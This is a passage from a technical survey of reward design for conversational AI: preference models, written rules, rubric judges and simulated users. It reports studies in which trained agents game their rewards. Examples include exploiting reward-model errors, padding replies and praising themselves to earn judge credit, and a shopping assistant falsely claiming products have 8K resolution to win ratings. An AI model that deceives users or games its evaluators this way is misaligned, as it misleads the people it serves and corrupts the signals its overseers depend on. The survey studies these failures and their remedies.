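Aouad and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that developers choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about their quality. New comparisons also get harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the original model's replies but only 67% of choices between the newest replies.

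Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores developers combine, for example by taking the lowest. A reply that exploits one model's mistake may then get a low score from the others. Lambert and Calandra cite research from 2023 in which ensembles partly reduced over-optimisation. An experiment by Bai and colleagues shows why an ensemble might work, though they didn't train on one. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their data and used one of them to reward the agent. The two models' scores were similar early in reinforcement learning, then diverged as the agent learned to exploit the model that supplied its reward.

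They also warned that both models could share a weakness. If raters in both halves like agreement, both models will reward it, and taking the lower score won't help. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the limit on the gain holds however developers use the comparisons, so an ensemble can preserve the gain a dataset provides but can't raise the limit.

Keeping a separate score for each quality makes some problems easier to see. Bai and colleagues plotted helpfulness and harmlessness separately and found that they had over-optimised harmlessness, which a single average could have hidden. Separate scores also let developers set minimum requirements, as LaMDA's developers did for safety. But someone still has to decide how to combine the scores, and comparisons of whole replies don't determine that.

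Personalised reward models address disagreement between raters most directly. With a separate score for each group, the agent in the earlier example could suit everyone by being warm with the 60% and brisk with the 40%. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups, but didn't test the idea. The agent would need to know which group a user belongs to, or learn it from her messages. Personalisation also wouldn't reduce sycophancy, because a score fitted to someone who enjoys flattery would reward more of it.

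Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler fix for that problem. Before Claude 2's reward model scored a reply, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. Replies selected using the new scores were more truthful than those selected using the original scores. The reward model could already score truthful replies above ones that agreed with the user to some extent, but it did so more reliably with the added request.

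## Can written criteria and AI judges replace a single score?

When a rater prefers "What happened?" to "I'm sorry", her choice doesn't show whether she liked the question or disliked the stock phrase. A reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other choices, and it may learn to reward qualities the developer never wanted, such as agreement. Developers can reduce this guesswork by writing down what they want and asking about each point separately.

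### From rules to principles

DeepMind tried written criteria with Sparrow, an agent that answered factual questions and could search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for Sparrow, including bans on threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings or a body. A ban on claiming to have a body might have ruled out Meena's claim that it had moved to Hawaii.

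Paid raters picked the best of several replies. In a separate task, each rater saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then reported whether Sparrow had. The researchers trained a preference model on the first set of judgements and a rule model on the second. Given a conversation and a rule, the rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. The reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, with both on similar scales, plus hand-written terms for valid and concise replies.

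Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more, but it also made the agent break more rules. When people tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It did no better than before on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and subtle slights. To protect raters from distressing material, Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules. They also suspect that many raters who compared replies had never worked with the rules, and so picked replies that broke them.

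Averaging scores over many rules can also hide a likely violation of one. Suppose a Sparrow response is certain to have followed 22 of 23 rules but has only a 1% chance of having followed the last. Its average rule score is still 0.96. To choose between finished responses, Glaese and colleagues used the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.82.

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic replaced human raters with a language model for judgements about harm. The researchers gave the model a conversation, two replies and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers then trained one reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and used it in reinforcement learning.

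"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" argues that developers always choose some principles, even if they leave them unstated. A list of 16 principles is short enough for anyone to read, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarize their combined effect.

Crowdworkers found the resulting agent less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it almost never dodged a question. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new agent, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the people who supplied the older agent's training data were not.

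With too much training, the agent began adding stock comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile messages. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They also found that the judge became overconfident when it reasoned before choosing, and the trained agent's replies became more extreme, so they limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference implies a score difference of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies a difference of only 0.41.

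### Marking a reply item by item

In *Constitutional AI*, a written principle still leads to one verdict on the whole reply. Many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. A person or a model writes the rubric, the agent writes several replies, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. A program then combines the marks:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

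Here $c_j$ is 1 if reply $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Training compares each reply's total with the group's average and makes replies that score above it more likely.

A rubric for replies to "I didn't get the job" might have three ordinary items, with their weights in brackets, and a veto that sets the total score to zero if the agent states something it can't know.

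| Reply | Acknowledges the disappointment (3) | Invites her to say more (4) | Suggests a next step (3) | Invents no facts (veto) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, that's hard. What happened?" | Yes | Yes | No | Pass | 0.70 |
| "I'm sorry. You could ask them for feedback on your answers." | Yes | No | Yes | Pass | 0.60 |
| "I'm sorry. They must have had an internal candidate. What happened? You could ask them for feedback." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail | 0 |

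The average is 0.43, so training makes the first two replies more likely and the third less likely. If the developer raises the weight on a next step from 3 to 5, the first reply's total falls to 0.58 and the second's rises to 0.67, so the reply with the advice scores highest. If she keeps the original weights but turns the veto into an ordinary item worth 2, the totals become 0.75, 0.67 and 0.83. The reply with the invented internal candidate then scores highest because it satisfies every other item.

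### How well it works

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on medicine and science. They had a language model read a reference answer to each question and write a rubric of about seven or eight items on average. The model labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

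In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on requests from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 other requests from the same collection.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
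| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than having a program add up separate marks, so the most successful version still ended with a single overall judgement.

A message like "I didn't get the job" has no reference answer, so the most relevant comparison for open conversation is between 23.9% and 32.0%, which is still a large gain. But HealthBench scores replies against rubrics, which probably favours models trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues say the method still needs testing on dialogue.

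They also found that the weights hardly mattered. A version without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. This may be because a long medical answer can meet nearly every criterion at once. The weights matter more for a two-sentence reply to bad news, which has to leave something out, because they determine which criteria take priority.

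*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a broader test on 130,000 real requests from WildChat. A 72-billion-parameter model looked at replies of varying quality, identified how they could fail, and wrote yes-or-no requirements with weights from 0 to 100. The same model then scored each new reply 25 times on each requirement, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check a requirement, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result counted for half the score. The researchers then trained a smaller model to prefer the reply with the higher total.

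| Training | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| AI judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| AI judge with checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The second and fourth rows use the same judge, so they are good evidence that the checklists themselves help. The title's claim about reward models holds for FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether replies follow detailed instructions. But the reward model did slightly better than the checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, which both use more general requests. "I didn't get the job" contains no instructions to turn into a checklist, so it is probably more like the general requests. The training data also left out conversations of more than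 two turns.

### Rubrics for empathy

Developers have begun to use rubrics for emotional support as well. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes a new rubric before each reply, with items for cognitive empathy (understanding the person's situation), affective empathy (responding to her feelings) and proactive empathy (helping her move forward). The model first writes a sentence about what her latest message calls for, then sets the weight of each category. It might give most of the weight to affective empathy after she says "I didn't get the job" and shift it to proactive empathy when she asks what to do next.

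This is more flexible than a fixed setting for a whole conversation, such as the share of turns that should contain a question. But it leaves the hardest decision, what the user needs now, to a model.

*PERM* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of three AI judgements as its reward: how well the agent has grasped the user's emotional state, how well its reply expresses this, and whether the user would feel understood. A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. Of the three agents with different mixes of warmth and advice, the balanced one has the highest harmonic mean, though no weighted sum could rank it first.

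The third judgement is a prediction of the user's reaction, so it may carry some of the risks of training on users' approval. For example, a user may well feel understood when the agent assures her that the interviewer was a fool, whether or not that is true.

### What the items leave out

Models write most of these rubrics, and a mistake in the question can carry over into the reward. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' science set asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric item for explaining how immulcifiers work has a weight of 4, while the most important items have a weight of 5. No item rewards an answer for pointing out that the word doesn't exist.

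A correct rubric can still leave out much of what matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge, then had three leading models from different companies compare its replies with the original model's. When given the rubric, the three chose the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the original model's reply on 78.4%.

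On seven-point scales, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. They explain that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or irrelevant.

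The longer replies also contained more false claims, which is a fault by any standard. The evidence of a decline therefore doesn't rest only on the verdict given without a rubric, which someone could object is just another AI's overall impression, the kind of judgment rubrics were supposed to improve on. It is less certain that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, because the researchers didn't train a model on more balanced ones. Gunjal and colleagues gained nothing from including pitfalls, though they suspect their model-written pitfalls were too vague to be useful.

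The rubric for the lost job has the same weakness. Three of its four items reward the agent for adding something, and none penalises length. A long reply that sympathises, asks a question and then lectures on interview technique would get full marks as long as it invented nothing.

### Judges that can be fooled

A judge can also give credit that a reply hasn't earned. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria the judge newly marked as met at each stage of training were rejected by all three leading models. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

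Three kinds of error were about equally common. The judge might accept a reply that met only half of a two-part requirement, for example by counting "I'm sorry to hear that" as both acknowledging the disappointment and asking about it. It might give credit for something the reply only implied. Or it might accept a reply that was only roughly on topic, such as by counting any remark about careers as a next step.

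The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same. A second judge may therefore miss the same things as the first. The figures exclude any error that at least one of the three leading models also made.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such weaknesses to see how an agent finds them. Each reply got its normal score from one judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a certain feature. The feature was particular words, a blessing, praise for the reply itself, or a set format. The agent wasn't told about the bonus, but it learned to earn it in six of eight training runs, beginning anywhere between step 68 and step 478.

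Self-praise did the most damage. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Normal training raised that score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test that another AI judges, some of the models that had learned such tricks showed little or no loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge also rewarded the tricks.

The agent learned a trick sooner if the feature it exploited already tended to appear in good replies early in training. This correlation comes from only six runs, but it is a bad sign for agents that give emotional support. Good replies to someone in distress often contain comforting phrases, so if the judge overvalued those phrases, an agent would probably learn to exploit this quickly.

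### Repairs

Some repairs change the rubric. The models in the checklist experiments sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply, which was apparently enough to satisfy many requirements. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the reply address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and suit the context. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes a more systematic method, which looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.

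Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and checked its scores every 20 steps against those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%, while the training judge's score kept rising. Reward models show the same pattern when developers optimise against them too hard.

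Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the items at each step, so a trick that satisfies one item no longer raises the score every time. They score all replies to the same prompt on the same items, which keeps the scores comparable. If two items are nearly equivalent, dropping each independently with a probability of 50% removes both only a quarter of the time, so the researchers also tried dropping similar items together.

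With half the items left out, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout raised the peak by only about two points, and hardly changed it on medical questions. So dropout mainly slows the decline, which helps a developer who doesn't know when to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that point without using a stronger judge. They show the trained model the rubric, have it write replies, and compare how likely it is to write those replies with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the stronger models' scores.

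With the strong judge, the measure kept improving until the end of training. Yet when the leading models compared the original model's replies with the trained model's without a rubric, they preferred the original's. The measure can show whether a model is still learning to satisfy its rubric, but it can't detect what the rubric left out.

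## Can simulated users supply the missing signal?

A rubric for a single reply leaves out what happens afterwards. "What happened?" is a good answer to "I didn't get the job" largely because of what the user says next and what the agent can then do for her. To compare replies by what follows them, developers can use a user simulator, a program or model that plays the user. They can restart the same conversation as often as they like and have the agent give a different reply each time, which they can't do with a real user.

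A simulator can do two separate jobs, writing the user's next message and scoring the conversation. Even if a model wrote messages that nobody could tell from a real user's, developers would still have to decide which conversations had gone well. In the 2016 experiment, for example, two copies of a chatbot talked to each other. The second copy only supplied later turns, and the score came from three hand-written formulas.

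### Scripts and imagined conversations

Older simulators for task-oriented dialogue often worked from an agenda, which is a stack of things to say. The simulator picks a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant for four and getting its phone number, and turns it into items on the stack. On each turn it takes one or more items from the top. If the agent asks about price, "cheap" moves to the top, and if the agent offers somewhere expensive, the simulator adds an objection. When the stack is empty, the simulator ends the conversation and checks the result against the goal.

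An agenda-based simulator can do both jobs because a developer has written the goal in a form a program can check. The simulated user says only what the rules allow. This approach works much better for dialogues about booking a table than for conversations about a rejection.

Language models made it possible to simulate users without rules. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write both sides of each conversation. For one task, recommending holiday activities, GPT-3.5 first invented travellers with different tastes, budgets and temperaments. It then wrote conversations between an agent and one of these travellers. The reward was 1 if GPT-3.5 had been instructed to make the agent succeed and 0 if it had been instructed to make the agent fail. Finally, GPT-3.5 revised the conversations, because the imagined travellers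 often revealed everything about themselves before the agent had asked.

The researchers used these conversations to train GPT-2, a much smaller model, without any live practice. Their method estimates how much reward usually follows each choice of token and shifts the model's probabilities accordingly:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward after adding token $a$ to the conversation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the estimate for the conversation as it stands. With $\beta = 2$, a token that raises the estimate by 0.5 becomes about 2.7 times as likely before rescaling. (A larger $\beta$ gives the reward more influence here, the opposite of its effect in a KL penalty.)

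This method can combine parts of different conversations. In one, the agent may give a confused user a second explanation much like the first and fail. In another, the agent asks what the user already knows and succeeds. An agent trained on both with reinforcement learning can learn to ask the confused user that question, even if no recorded agent did so at that point. To test this, Hong and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation of the same conversations. Twelve people rated their overall satisfaction with each agent from 1 to 5.

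| Training on the imagined conversations | Teaching a concept | Recommending activities |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all of them | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Imitate only the successful ones | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The gap is large, but the test favoured reinforcement learning because the researchers looked for user behaviour that the data covered poorly, played those difficult users themselves and showed raters the resulting conversations. They expected the two methods to perform about equally well on average. The reward also reflects how GPT-3.5 portrays a successful conversation, which nobody compared with what real travellers would have enjoyed.

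Hong and colleagues also compared the GPT-2 agent with GPT-3.5 in the same role, using 50 simulated travellers. GPT-2's first recommendation was right 44% of the time and GPT-3.5's was right 18% of the time, but by the end of the conversation their success rates were 86% and 82%. The simulated travellers had been told which activity they would enjoy and often described it plainly, the researchers explain, but real people may not know what they want.

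### Judging a reply by what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a simulator to score individual replies during training. The reward for a reply $m$ is the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. To estimate the average, the program lets the agent continue the conversation with GPT-4o-mini, which has instructions to play a user with that goal. It samples several continuations, limits each to a few turns, and scores the resulting conversations with

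$$R^* = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

The middle term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Task success is measured by whether code passes its tests, whether a mathematical answer is correct, or how closely a document matches a reference article.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code immediately, guessing that the user wants punctuation and common words removed. Reply B asks about such choices first. An AI judge that saw only the two replies preferred A. Scored on task success alone, both got zero, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. When the program sampled the next turns, B scored much higher because the user's answers led to a correct function.

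Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these rewards and compared it with the same model given just an instruction to ask questions. All users in this table are simulated.

| Measure | Original model | Instructed to ask questions | Trained on continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: match with reference article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: passes tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
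| Mathematics: correct answer | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative. The 32% gain in mathematics, for example, amounts to eight more correct answers out of 200. Interactivity improved far more, but AI judges rated it in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that such judges rate highly.

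The trained model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it did so for 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90% for the original.

Real people still preferred the trained model. Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants. 57% of those who used the trained model rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model, and they needed 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything." Another disliked having to repeat information to the trained model. These results suggest that training a model with a simulated user can help real users, at least when they are writing a document.

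### Ratings after the outcome

Those participants rated their documents immediately. In other conversations, the user can't judge the agent's help until later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the shopper had to rely on what it told her. They trained language models on ratings from a simulated shopper at the end of each chat. Satisfaction rose during training, but the shoppers made worse purchases. For example, when a shopper needed an 8K television, the trained assistant claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, though neither did.

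To remedy this, Liang and colleagues simulate what happens next before asking for the rating. The simulated shopper decides what to buy, another model determines whether the product meets her needs, and then she rates the assistant. A shopper who rates the chat straight away has to predict the outcome from what the assistant has told her, so the assistant can earn a better rating by misleading her. If the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, the assistant gains nothing from a false claim. They argue that this holds even if the outcome is sometimes wrong, because the assistant can't influence the simulation's errors.

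They then tested two assistants with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. Buyers could return the product. Benefit is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Ratings used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Average benefit | Regretted the choice |
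|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given straight after the chat | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally well at first, although one left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Asking users only how much they liked the chat would have missed this difference. This is good evidence for waiting until the outcome is known before rating an assistant, and simulation shortens that wait.

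However, the outcome in the shop can be worked out from a table of product features. No such table exists for the user who lost out on a job, so a model would have to invent what happens to her over the next month. If she usually gets a job offer in the simulation after receiving interview tips, the agent will be rewarded for giving interview tips, whether or not they help real people. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect need more adaptive simulation.

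### Users who are too helpful

Even over a few turns, a simulated user may behave quite differently from a real one. Most developers instruct a general assistant to play the user, but such assistants are trained to be clear, complete and cooperative. A real user may write only "I didn't get the job." An assistant playing her may add that this is her third rejection, that she blames the second interview and that she wants sympathy before advice. An agent trained with this simulated user doesn't need to learn to ask "What happened?"

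*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference. The researchers listed the points each user wanted to convey in conversations from WildChat, then had simulators act out the same goals. Real users conveyed 56% of their points in the first message, while two assistants playing users conveyed 70% to 77%. Real users needed about 34 words per point, while the assistants needed between 77 and 190.

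Helpful simulated users also make agents look better than they are. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench, the customer-service test. The same agent's success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading assistants played the customers.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced an alternative called UserLM, a model trained on the users' side of recorded conversations to predict the person's next message instead of the assistant's. Gul and colleagues explain that such simulators sound more natural but often stray from the goals they were given. In their tests, 31% of the original UserLM's messages conveyed none of the user's points, compared with 7% of real users' messages. In one example, it ended the conversation before conveying everything the user wanted. An agent could then fail because the simulated customer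 never mentioned an important requirement.

### Rewards for the simulator

To get users who sound natural and still stay on task, Gul and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the simulator itself. They therefore had to specify what makes a good simulated user, and chose

$$r = q\,(c + n + e)$$

The first factor, $q$, is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage, $c$, is the share of the user's points that the simulator conveys. Naturalness, $n$, is 1 if a detector classifies the messages as human-written, and 0 otherwise. The last term, $e$, is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying every point, −0.2 if it ends the conversation too early and 0 if it never ends it.

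If developers rewarded only coverage and a proper ending, a simulator could score very well by stating everything in its first message, which is unnatural. Suppose the user has four points to make. A simulator that states them all at once and then stops scores 1.2, while one that talks naturally but stops after three points scores 0.55. If the detector flags only the first conversation as artificial, adding the naturalness term changes the totals to 1.2 and 1.55, so the natural conversation scores higher.

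Gul and colleagues name this kind of overloaded first message as a risk, but they observed the simulator learning to fool the detector. Within 75 training steps, it was earning the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. They therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, much as researchers kept retraining the discriminator for the adversarial chatbots of 2017.

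The choice of naturalness reward made a big difference to how often a conversation fooled at least one of three detectors used for testing, as the table shows.

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| AI judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| AI judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Detector trained once | 11.3% |
| Detector retrained throughout | 71.8% |

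Three of the four attempts to reward naturalness produced less natural simulated users than not rewarding it. The successful version, UserLM-2.0, met all the requirements in 46.2% of its conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users.

UserLM-2.0 is still fairly easy to recognise. One of the three test detectors was trained specifically to spot its conversations, and gave them an average probability of 9.4% of being real. Before reinforcement learning, the corresponding figure was 25.3%. So reinforcement learning made the simulator better at conveying its goal, but also gave it habits that a dedicated detector could find.

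Phan and colleagues at Meta tried to train simulated users to show more of the behaviour that makes real users difficult. They started with recorded user messages, then added a dataset in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. They used these reports to derive 13 kinds of behaviour, such as judging replies by criteria the user hasn't mentioned, gradually changing the requirements and failing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator earned rewards for showing a given behaviour at a suitable moment, naturally and consistently with the task. It lost reward if it merely described the behaviour, for example by announcing that it was impatient.

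On a test that compares simulated conversations with real ones, keeping a consistent persona was no longer the main difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 99.3 out of 100 for consistency, almost the same as MIMESIS. The models differed more in how their simulated users paced the conversation and revealed information. MIMESIS scored 91.2 for pacing, and Claude Opus 5 scored 72.5. A model can evidently keep the same persona for an entire conversation and still tell the agent everything far too soon.

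### Does a better simulator make a better agent?

One sceptical argument is that reinforcement learning can help a dialogue agent only as far as its simulator is good. The main advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation is that the agent can try new replies and learn from failures. Companies don't want real customers to suffer those failures, so the agent has to practise with simulated ones. But nobody can predict what a particular user wants. If they could, the agent could provide it without a conversation. Developers are then left with improving the scores, which requires labelling conversations, and supervised learning needs good labels too.

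In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give the most direct test of whether the simulator matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same method and the same AI judges, varying only the simulated user. They first compared each trained copy with the untrained assistant on requests from WildBench. For two of the copies, 283 people then compared the replies side by side over at least five turns of a writing task.

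| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Same, with real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| Assistant with a random personality | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with an ordinary assistant playing the user had no detectable benefit for people, although it raised the judges' average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulated user. When the more realistic simulator played the user, the trained assistant scored only 72.9. It had apparently learned to handle one predictable partner, much as the 2017 negotiating agent learned to beat the imitator it practiced against.

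Using a more capable model to role-play the user didn't help. But when the simulator had learned from real messages, increasing its size from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's WildBench win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. The realistic simulator's advantage over the role-playing one was greatest in creative writing, and there was no clear difference between them in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that problem-solving ability matters more when there is a correct answer.

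These results support the claim that a poor simulator limits the agent, but weaken the claim that developers can't improve the simulated user. The simulated user only has to expose the agent to roughly the range of things that people say, which doesn't require predicting what one person will say.

CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and it did help real people. Its results may differ from those of Suh and colleagues because Wu and colleagues rewarded success against reference solutions, started from a different model and told their simulator to copy the style of the user's earlier messages. So role-playing simulators may be good enough for some purposes. Suh and colleagues also can't rule out a small benefit, because their margin of error is about four points.

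MIMESIS gives further evidence for realistic simulators, though only from simulated tests. Phan and colleagues tested their agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, and with nine simulators that none of the agents had trained with. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1, while those trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 and scored higher with each of the nine simulators.

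A simulated user can also help with credit assignment. Before each message, MIMESIS writes a private thought, for example that the advice came too early. Another model turns this thought and the user's next message into a short coaching note on the agent's previous reply. Training then gives more weight to the tokens in that reply that the note would have made more likely. This raised the average score to 31.1. However, the thoughts are a model's guesses about a user, and any systematic mistake in them would affect the agent's training.

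Making the simulated user more difficult isn't enough. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created "weak" users by randomly deleting sentences from a cooperative user's replies before the agent saw them. They trained agents with either complete or incomplete replies and tested each agent with both. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench's shop tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The incomplete replies were missing about 40% of their sentences.

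| Replies in training | Shop: complete | Shop: incomplete | Booking: complete | Booking: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Incomplete | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Incomplete, with the researchers' own method | 51.0% | 42.7% | 87.1% | 81.5% |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, practising with weak users prepared the agent for weak users no better than practising with clear ones did. Telling the agent to expect missing information made it ask five times as often after a reply with missing sentences, but its success rate hardly changed. Asking at the right moment helped much more than asking every time.

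The method in the last row makes the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. The program finds turns from different attempts that reached the same situation and compares what happened afterwards. It can then credit a useful question rather than every turn in a successful conversation. The agent also started with a short stage of imitation, so the last two rows differ in more than credit assignment. But another method that started with the same imitation stage did much worse on the booking tasks, which suggests that imitation wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

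Randomly deleted sentences aren't much like human reticence. A real user who leaves something out may be embarrassed, uncertain or waiting to be asked, whereas these simulated users behaved as if they had already said everything. Bao and colleagues therefore show that harder practice isn't automatically useful, which is consistent with the gains from more realistic practice. But their results suggest that the sceptical argument leaves out the training method, since a better way of assigning credit improved the agent without changing the simulated user.

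The argument's point about scores is harder to answer. The booking tasks can be scored against a correct outcome, and the shopping assistant against a table of product features. For open conversation, Suh and colleagues had a language model read each recorded conversation and summarise what the user had wanted. The simulator acted on this summary, and the AI judges used it to score the assistant, which never saw it. If someone wrote "I didn't get the job", received a reply and left, the summary would be a guess, and the assistant would learn to satisfy that guess.

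## Once a goal is written down, does it matter which kind of training is used?

Either kind of training could teach the assistant to satisfy that guess. A developer who has a score for each reply can use it as a reward or to choose which replies the model should imitate. The two options are similar, and under ideal conditions they produce the same policy.

### Imitation with weights

A policy-gradient update moves the parameters in the direction $r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is a reply the policy produced and $r$ is its reward. A supervised update moves them in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is a recorded reply. The supervised update is therefore a policy-gradient update in which every recorded reply gets a reward of 1.

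Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, put the rewards back into the supervised formula and maximise

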